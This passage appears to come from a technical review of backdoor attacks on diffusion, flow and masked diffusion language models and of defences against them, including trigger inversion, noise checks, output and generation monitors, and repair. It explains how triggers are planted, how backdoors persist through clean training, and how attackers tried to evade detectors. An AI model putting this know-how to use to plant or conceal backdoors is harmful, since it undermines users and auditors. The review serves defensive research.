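The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning raises more doubt. With λ at zero, BadDLM is ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, so a small λ should give similar results. At the smallest value that Zhai and colleagues tried, the attack on LLaDA's refusals succeeded 28% of the time, against 48% for ordinary fine-tuning, while the code attack succeeded 77% of the time, against 52%. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that something besides the masking differed, perhaps the poisoned examples. Success still rose steeply for all four targets as λ increased to the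 value used in the main tests, which is better evidence that the masking matters.

### Where the two attacks agree

Both attacks change how training corrupts poisoned examples but not clean ones, and both train with a form of the usual cross-entropy. ShadowMask changes what a corrupted token turns into, and BadDLM changes how often training corrupts certain tokens. In both, the trigger is in the text that the model reads. The attacker has to run the training, because someone who only contributes documents can't control how the training software masks them.

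BadDLM also shows that a backdoor does not need a second starting state. Its triggered and clean answers both start fully masked, and the prompt alone determines which mapping applies. Choosing a different source distribution is therefore one way to backdoor a masked text model, but an attacker with the same access can also plant a backdoor without changing the source.

Both teams found data poisoning weaker than their own attack, although each had an interest in that result. Both also report that their backdoors largely survive further training on clean data. Neither attack has been shown to work beyond masked models, and Zhai and colleagues say theirs does not apply to diffusion language models that corrupt text with random words instead of masks.

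### Against autoregressive models

Despite these success rates, the data poisoning results suggest that masked diffusion models are, if anything, less vulnerable than autoregressive ones. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 90 poisoned examples among 4,500 were enough for a success rate above 90% on autoregressive models. Zhai and colleagues used 400 among 4,000 on masked diffusion models and reached only 38% to 54% with ordinary fine-tuning.

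Differences in training could plausibly explain such a gap. Each time an autoregressive model trains on a poisoned example, it has to predict the first token of the target from the prompt alone. Under an even masking schedule, a masked model trains with a five-token target completely hidden in only one pass out of six on average, so it would need more passes or more examples to learn the same link from the trigger to the target.

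But the experiments differ in their models, targets, training settings and measures of success, any of which could explain the gap. The pretraining results are also hard to compare. WikiText-103 contains about 103 million words, or roughly 200,000 sequences of the length that Cao and colleagues used, so a 0.1% share is about 200 poisoned sequences. Data poisoning mostly failed at that level in the masked model, although a similar number, 250 documents, was enough in Souly and colleagues' autoregressive models. However, the small masked model saw its training data about 90 times, whereas large language models usually see most documents only once or a few times. Souly and colleagues' attack also only had to produce gibberish, while Cao and colleagues required an exact sentence or command.

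Neither attack paper includes an autoregressive model trained on the same poisoned data. Zhai and colleagues took their baselines from work on autoregressive models but applied them only to LLaDA and Dream. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard procedure for testing attacks on large language models, but it predates LLaDA and Dream.

In a matched test, researchers would train an autoregressive and a masked model of the same size on the same text, with the same poisoned documents and number of passes, and score both on the same target. This would not need a large laboratory, since Cao and colleagues trained their small models on two workstation graphics cards.

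## Whether a defender can find and remove these backdoors

A backdoored network can learn separate mappings for triggered and ordinary inputs because the inputs differ, and a defender may be able to measure that difference. How much this helps depends on whether the defender can see the starting noise, the prompt, the weights or the steps of generation.

### Measuring the starting noise

The simplest way to check starting noise is to square every number in it and add up the squares. For clean noise the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the expected sum is 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3072) ≈ 78.

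The blended trigger that Qi and Xu used changes this total drastically. Their triggered noise is 0.6 · ε + 0.4 · δ, where every value in the Hello Kitty picture δ lies between −1 and 1. The expected total is therefore

0.6² × 3072 + 0.4² × ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.52 × 3072 ≈ 1,597

This is about 19 standard deviations below the clean value. Individual triggered draws vary by only about 39, so the two kinds of noise almost never overlap.

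Other triggers barely affect the total. The white square replaces each number it covers with 0.9 plus a tenth of the ordinary noise, so the squared values there average 0.82 instead of 1. The table assumes that the white square covers a tenth of the picture.

| Starting noise | Expected total of squares | Distance from clean noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,072 | – |
| Blended picture | at most 1,597 | at least 18.8 standard deviations |
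| White square | 3,017 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Uniform shift of 0.1 | 3,103 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| One fixed draw of ordinary noise | about 3,072 | none to speak of |

Averaging the numbers reveals the uniform shift, and checking small areas reveals the square, because its values are nearly all alike. A practical check would have to combine several such measurements.

The detector in *DisDet* converts the whole histogram of the noise into a probability distribution and computes the KL divergence between this distribution and the one for clean noise. It flags any noise whose divergence is more than three standard deviations above the clean average, a threshold that lets through more than 99.8% of clean draws. The detector caught 100% of the triggered noise from BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. The paper also reports a trigger designed to evade the detector, which passes almost every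 time.

This test doesn't use the model, so it should work as well for flow models as for diffusion models. Qi and Xu's blended noise has the same form as TrojDiff's. They tried two other defences but don't report checking the noise directly.

Such checks cannot find Qi and Xu's triggers, which are fixed draws of ordinary noise, or triggers in prompts or camera images. They also require access to the noise. A defender who runs the sampling software can keep out every noise trigger without a detector by drawing fresh noise from a trusted random number generator. Checking the noise is therefore most useful to a service that lets customers supply their own noise.

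### Recovering the trigger from a diffusion model

Someone who downloads a suspect model has its weights but usually no input that contains the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger from the weights alone, by starting with a guess and adjusting it until the model responds as a backdoored model would.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such defence for diffusion models. It searches for a pattern that appears in the network's noise estimate at half strength, because it assumes, according to *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), that the trigger does so. It then generates pictures from the recovered trigger and flags the model if they look too similar to one another. Neither step suits TrojDiff, because its network does not predict the trigger and its target can be a varied class of pictures.

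Mo and colleagues designed TERD to work without knowing how strongly the trigger appears in the output. On triggered noise, a backdoored network F gives roughly

F(x) ≈ ε − d(t) · r

where r is the trigger and d(t) depends on the attack. The defender doesn't know d(t), but can remove it by comparing two noise draws, ε and ε′, that carry the same trigger:

[F(x) − ε] − [F(x′) − ε′] ≈ 0

TERD searches for an r that brings the left side close to zero. It also favors larger patterns, because otherwise r = 0, which is ordinary noise, would be a solution.

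To construct x and x′, the defender also needs the attacker's target picture. The picture has almost no weight in the noisiest 1% of the diffusion process, so TERD substitutes random noise for it there. After 3,000 rounds of optimisation, TERD runs the model for ten sampling steps from the estimated trigger to get a rough target picture. It then refines the trigger for another 1,000 rounds using this picture.

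A defender can use the recovered trigger to test both inputs and models. To test an input, TERD calculates whether the noise is more probable under the ordinary distribution or under one centred on the trigger. This comparison uses the same likelihood ratio that determines w, the probability that a point came from a triggered pair. A trigger that an ideal network recognises easily is therefore also easy for a defender to recognise once recovered. To test a model, TERD measures how far the recovered distribution is from ordinary noise, a distance that should be close to zero if the model is clean.

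Mo and colleagues trained the final classifier on five clean models and 50 models with one type of BadDiffusion backdoor, then compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 models. The table shows how many models each method classified correctly.

| Attack | Elijah, clean models | Elijah, backdoored models | TERD, clean models | TERD, backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
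| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62% | 100% | 100% |

Elijah's 100% detection rate on TrojDiff doesn't show that it can tell backdoored models from clean ones, because it also flagged every clean model in that test. Its results on clean models range from perfect to almost entirely wrong, which suggests that its classifier did not transfer between settings. A competing team ran these tests, so they may understate what Elijah can do.

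TERD also classified every model correctly when Mo and colleagues set its threshold from clean models alone, and when they applied the CIFAR-10 detector to models trained on CelebA and CelebA-HQ. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train a model from scratch. The recovered triggers were far from exact, but evidently close enough to show that a model has a backdoor. For VillanDiffusion, they were on average 30 units from the true triggers, while the maximum length of an image vector with values between −1 and 1 is about 55.

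Mo and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by using a weaker trigger. When they reduced the triggers to as little as a tenth of their strength, TERD missed some of the backdoored models, but those models also produced much worse ordinary pictures. For the attacks they tested, this is good evidence that the separation an attacker needs can expose the backdoor. But by the earlier calculation of w, an ideal network could separate much fainter triggers without harming its ordinary pictures, so better training might weaken the trade-off.

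TERD covers only triggers in the starting noise. Mo and colleagues left out prompt triggers because they expected defenders to stop them easily by cleaning the text encoder or inspecting the data. Later results suggest that prompt triggers are harder to stop than they expected.

### Trigger inversion on a flow model

Qi and Xu report that TrojFlow evaded their own adaptations of TERD and of UFID, a detector that compares outputs. They attribute TERD's failure to a difference in training targets. A diffusion network's target is the noise alone, and the picture hardly matters when the input is close to pure noise. A rectified flow's target is x_1 − x_0, which contains the picture x_0 at full strength at every time. TERD can substitute random noise for the unknown picture in the input, but the same substitution makes the training target wrong.

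The assumption does fail for flow models, but this may not be what defeated TERD. The method compares two draws, and if both use the same substitute picture, it cancels:

[v(x) − (x_1 − x_0)] − [v(x′) − (x_1′ − x_0)] = v(x) − v(x′) − (x_1 − x_1′)

At t = 1, the ideal velocity for a triggered start is x_1 minus the average target picture. That average cancels too, so the expression is zero at the true trigger, as TERD requires.

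TERD's results on consistency models also count against this explanation. Those models learn to output a picture rather than noise, so their training target depends on the data as well, but Mo and colleagues report 100% detection on them after adapting the method.

TERD's negative result may be due to the way Qi and Xu adapted it to flow models. They ran it at times between 0.99 and 1, where the straight-line formula gives the picture a weight of at most 1%. Their printed procedure adds the substitute picture at full weight, so the network would receive inputs unlike any it had trained on. Their description of the training target also has the opposite sign from the target in their loss. With the wrong sign, the two sides would no longer cancel at the true trigger. Either discrepancy could be a misprint that isn't in the code, but together they make the negative result hard to interpret.

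The evidence that trigger inversion fails is a set of recovered trigger images, without detection rates. The images are for the horse class with the blended trigger, which a noise check would catch easily. A better test would use the correct weights for the straight-line path and run the detector on many clean and backdoored flow models. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear whether trigger inversion works on flow models.

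### Comparing several outputs

A defender without access to the weights can look for signs of a backdoor in the model's outputs. The detector in *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes small changes to an input, generates a picture from each version, and measures how similar the pictures are. Ordinary inputs should give varied pictures, while triggered ones should keep producing the attacker's target.

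The calculation for the faint uniform trigger shows why this can work. If the defender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in a triggered start, the log ratio in favour of the trigger typically changes by about 0.55, which is small compared with its mean of 15.4. An ideal network would still treat the altered start as triggered and generate the target from it.

UFID depends on the trigger producing much the same image every time. This holds when the target is one fixed image, but not when the trigger changes only a small part of the image or replaces one object with another. UFID also has to generate several images for each input, so running it on every request takes a lot of compute.

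### Watching an image form

*Backdoor Sentinel*, from February 2026, looks for signs of a backdoor while the model is generating. In an ordinary run, the network's noise estimates change smoothly from one step to the next. A trigger can cause a sudden change when it diverts the image towards the target. The detector measures

change at step t = mean squared difference between the noise estimates at steps t and t − 1

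It compares this with the mean and standard deviation for 500 clean prompts at the same step. It flags a prompt if the change at any monitored step exceeds the mean by a set number of standard deviations, between 2.5 and 6 depending on the step.

The intended user is an outside auditor who cannot see the model's weights. The company running the model provides its noise estimates and a set of clean prompts, so the audit depends on the company's honesty. The auditor also has to know the sampling settings, because accuracy fell sharply when the guidance strength differed between the clean baseline and the test.

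The researchers compared several detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4 against attacks triggered by the prompt. The attacks included the two prompt-trigger variants based on the work of Zhai, Pu and colleagues, one that edits the model's weights directly (EvilEdit), and one that uses a technique for personalising models. The detector NaviT2I measures how prompt words affect the network's activity in the first step. Guessing would be right about half the time.

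| Attack | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token trigger | 51% | 91% | 94% |
| Longer text trigger | 59% | 75% | 91% |
| EvilEdit | 54% | 63% | 74% |
| VillanDiffusion | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Personalisation | 67% | 53% | 75% |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 86% |

UFID did well only against VillanDiffusion, whose triggered images are nearly identical. NaviT2I was less effective against the personalisation attack, which mostly disturbs the middle and later steps. Backdoor Sentinel was the most accurate against every attack, but it still misclassified about a quarter of the prompts for the EvilEdit and personalisation attacks.

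The detector's designers ran this comparison themselves. BackdoorDM, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, would allow a more neutral comparison of defences under common conditions, but it doesn't include flow models, so it can't show whether they are harder to defend.

*Backdoor Sentinel* does include one test on a flow model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The researchers replaced the noise estimates with the change in the image itself between steps, and tested only the two prompt triggers from Zhai and colleagues' attack. The averages for those two triggers allow a comparison with older models:

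| Model | Training | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Diffusion | 81% | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Diffusion | 85% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flow matching | 51% | 81% |

Detection was harder on Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, where NaviT2I did no better than chance. This is the best available sign that defences built for diffusion models may lose accuracy on flow models. Flow matching may not be the cause, because Stable Diffusion 3 also has a different network design and the researchers had to change the measurement.

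An accuracy of 81% would be too low for screening ordinary traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger and the detector erred on 19% of both clean and triggered prompts, it would raise about 235 false alarms for each trigger it caught. An auditor could still use the detector to choose prompts for closer inspection.

The designers also tried an attack that trained the model to hide the signal. Detection became less accurate, but the quality of both ordinary and triggered pictures fell significantly. As with TERD's weakened triggers, hiding the backdoor had a drawback for the attacker, though here the drawback was a side effect of one particular training penalty.

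### Removing a backdoor from an image generator

After *Backdoor Sentinel* flags a prompt, it uses that prompt to retrain the model. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original words, and so keep the trigger, which is still unidentified. A second image generator, which does not respond to the trigger, draws a normal picture for each version. The repair then trains the suspect model for 50 steps toward the normal pictures and away from the backdoored ones, mainly at the times when the anomaly appeared. The repair takes about three minutes on one GPU.

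On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the repair reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. It usually reduced image quality somewhat too, as FID for ordinary prompts rose by four to eight points for three of the attacks. The average FID hardly changed, going from 42.9 to 42.4, because FID fell by about 20 points for the fourth.

The second generator in these tests was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model being repaired. A defender who had that copy could often use it instead. The repair makes more sense for a company that has fine-tuned a backdoored model on its own data and doesn't want to lose that work. The researchers also repaired Stable Diffusion XL with the same reference model, but they don't report repairing a flow model.

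Older methods that edit a concept out of the model did less well. One of them, UCE, reduced the average success rate to 23.2% but more than doubled the FID on ordinary prompts. To use such methods, a defender must know which words form the trigger, and erasing ordinary words can impair how the model processes them. For example, if the trigger makes the prompt "beautiful dog" produce a zebra, deleting the link to zebras doesn't make the model generate a dog again.

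### Defending a robot

*FlowHijack* reports that its backdoors in the robot policy π0 got past the defences its own researchers chose and ran. It says that compressing the camera images or adding noise to them had little effect, but gives no figures for either.

They tested two other defences. One rejected movements that ended too far from where the task required the arm to be. With a 10-centimetre limit, it cut the success rate of the fixed-pose attack from 100% to 17.8% and that of the offset attack from 100% to 82.2%. The policy's performance without a trigger fell by less than one percentage point. The filter requires the correct end point, which might be available for a repetitive factory task but often would not be for a household robot.

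The other defence was further training on clean demonstrations:

| Clean training steps | Attack success, Goal tasks | Attack success, Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72.8% |
| 3,000 | 86.7% | 64.7% |
| 5,000 | 69.8% | 58.2% |
| 10,000 | 67.7% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 5,000 steps, and the backdoor was still dangerous after 10,000. The researchers suggest that the backdoor occupies a part of the weights that clean training barely changes. A simpler explanation is that clean demonstrations don't contain the trigger, so they barely constrain what the model does when it appears.

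This suggests a defender should add demonstrations where the robot behaves correctly with the trigger present. If the trigger is an upside-down cup, a few recordings with upside-down cups might weaken the backdoor more than thousands of ordinary ones. But the defender would have to know or guess the trigger, and *FlowHijack* doesn't test this approach. It also doesn't test whether a defender could detect the backdoor from the velocity field, as *Backdoor Sentinel* does with noise estimates.

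### Finding a trigger word in a prompt

Masked diffusion language models can fill in a blank anywhere in a text, so a defender can remove any word from a prompt and have the model predict what belongs there. UNMASK, a defence by Wang and colleagues, uses this ability to look for a word that strongly affects the answer but has no clear reason to be in the prompt.

UNMASK measures the influence of one prompt token by masking it and comparing the model's predictions for the blank answer before and after. It computes the KL divergence at each answer position and averages the five largest values. It uses only the model's first prediction, without generating the answer.

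Many harmless words also have a strong influence. In a request for a Python program, for example, the word "Python" changes the whole answer. UNMASK therefore also measures how independent a token is from its surroundings. Let c be the probability that the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m the probability when the whole prompt is masked. Then

independence = m / (m + c)

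suspicion = influence × independence

A word's independence is 0.01 if the rest of the prompt makes it 99 times as probable, and 0.5 if the rest of the prompt makes no difference. It approaches 1 as the context makes the word less probable. UNMASK flags a prompt when its most suspicious token scores above a threshold set on clean prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, covering ShadowMask and BadDLM. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average, while the best of seven older defences they adapted to masked models detected 54.8%. UNMASK also identified the right token more than 99% of the time. Checking a prompt took less than a second, and generating an answer took at least five times as long when the model handled one prompt at a time.

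The score is the product of two measures, influence and independence, and neither is reliable alone. In tests on eight groups of models, influence alone detected between 2% and 96% of triggered prompts, depending on the group, and independence alone detected between 66% and 100%. The combined score detected at least 99% in every group.

The researchers then tried to defeat their own detector. Across several tests with new triggers, it caught at least 61% of triggered prompts. When they instead penalised the trigger's influence during training, attack success fell from 82% to 6% at the smallest penalty in their main comparison. A trigger is useful only if it changes the model's answer, and in that experiment the attacker could not remove the early sign of this change without removing most of the backdoor. The experiment covered only one training setup, and the researchers note in their mathematical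 analysis that a token's full effect may not be visible in the first prediction.

The UNMASK team overlaps with the teams behind both attacks, and nobody independent has yet tested the defence on an attack its designers did not know. Wang and colleagues also adapted the competing defences themselves, so those methods might do better if someone else adapted them. Like *Backdoor Sentinel*, UNMASK would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 had a trigger, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 50 false alarms for each prompt with a trigger.

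### Removing a backdoor from a text model

UNMASK uses the trigger it has found to repair the model. It gives an ordinary prompt to a frozen copy of the backdoored model, the teacher. A second copy, the student, gets the same prompt with the trigger inserted and learns to produce the teacher's answer. The student also trains on the prompt without the trigger, to preserve its normal behaviour. The defender doesn't need a clean model or correct answers, because a backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

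Repair with 512 clean prompts and 600 training steps cut average attack success from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the quality of ordinary answers at 3.57 out of 5 before the repair and 3.56 after, but one model's rating dropped from 3.76 to 3.38.

Ordinary training on clean text is far less effective, as both attack teams found, probably because, as with the robot, the trigger never appears in the training data. UNMASK's repair trains the model on that word.

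*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* presented a defence before UNMASK, although Wang and colleagues call UNMASK the first backdoor defence for masked diffusion language models. The earlier defence dealt with ordinary data poisoning and UNMASK with altered masking, so neither result shows how well the defence would work against the other type of attack.

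UNMASK can only find a trigger in a prompt that contains it. A company that runs every prompt through UNMASK may catch the first attempt to use the backdoor and then repair the model. Someone who wants to know whether a downloaded model is safe before using it has no such prompt, and would have to search through possible triggers. UFID and *Backdoor Sentinel* have the same limitation. Of the defences tested here, only trigger inversion works without a triggered input, and it has so far succeeded only with triggers in starting noise.
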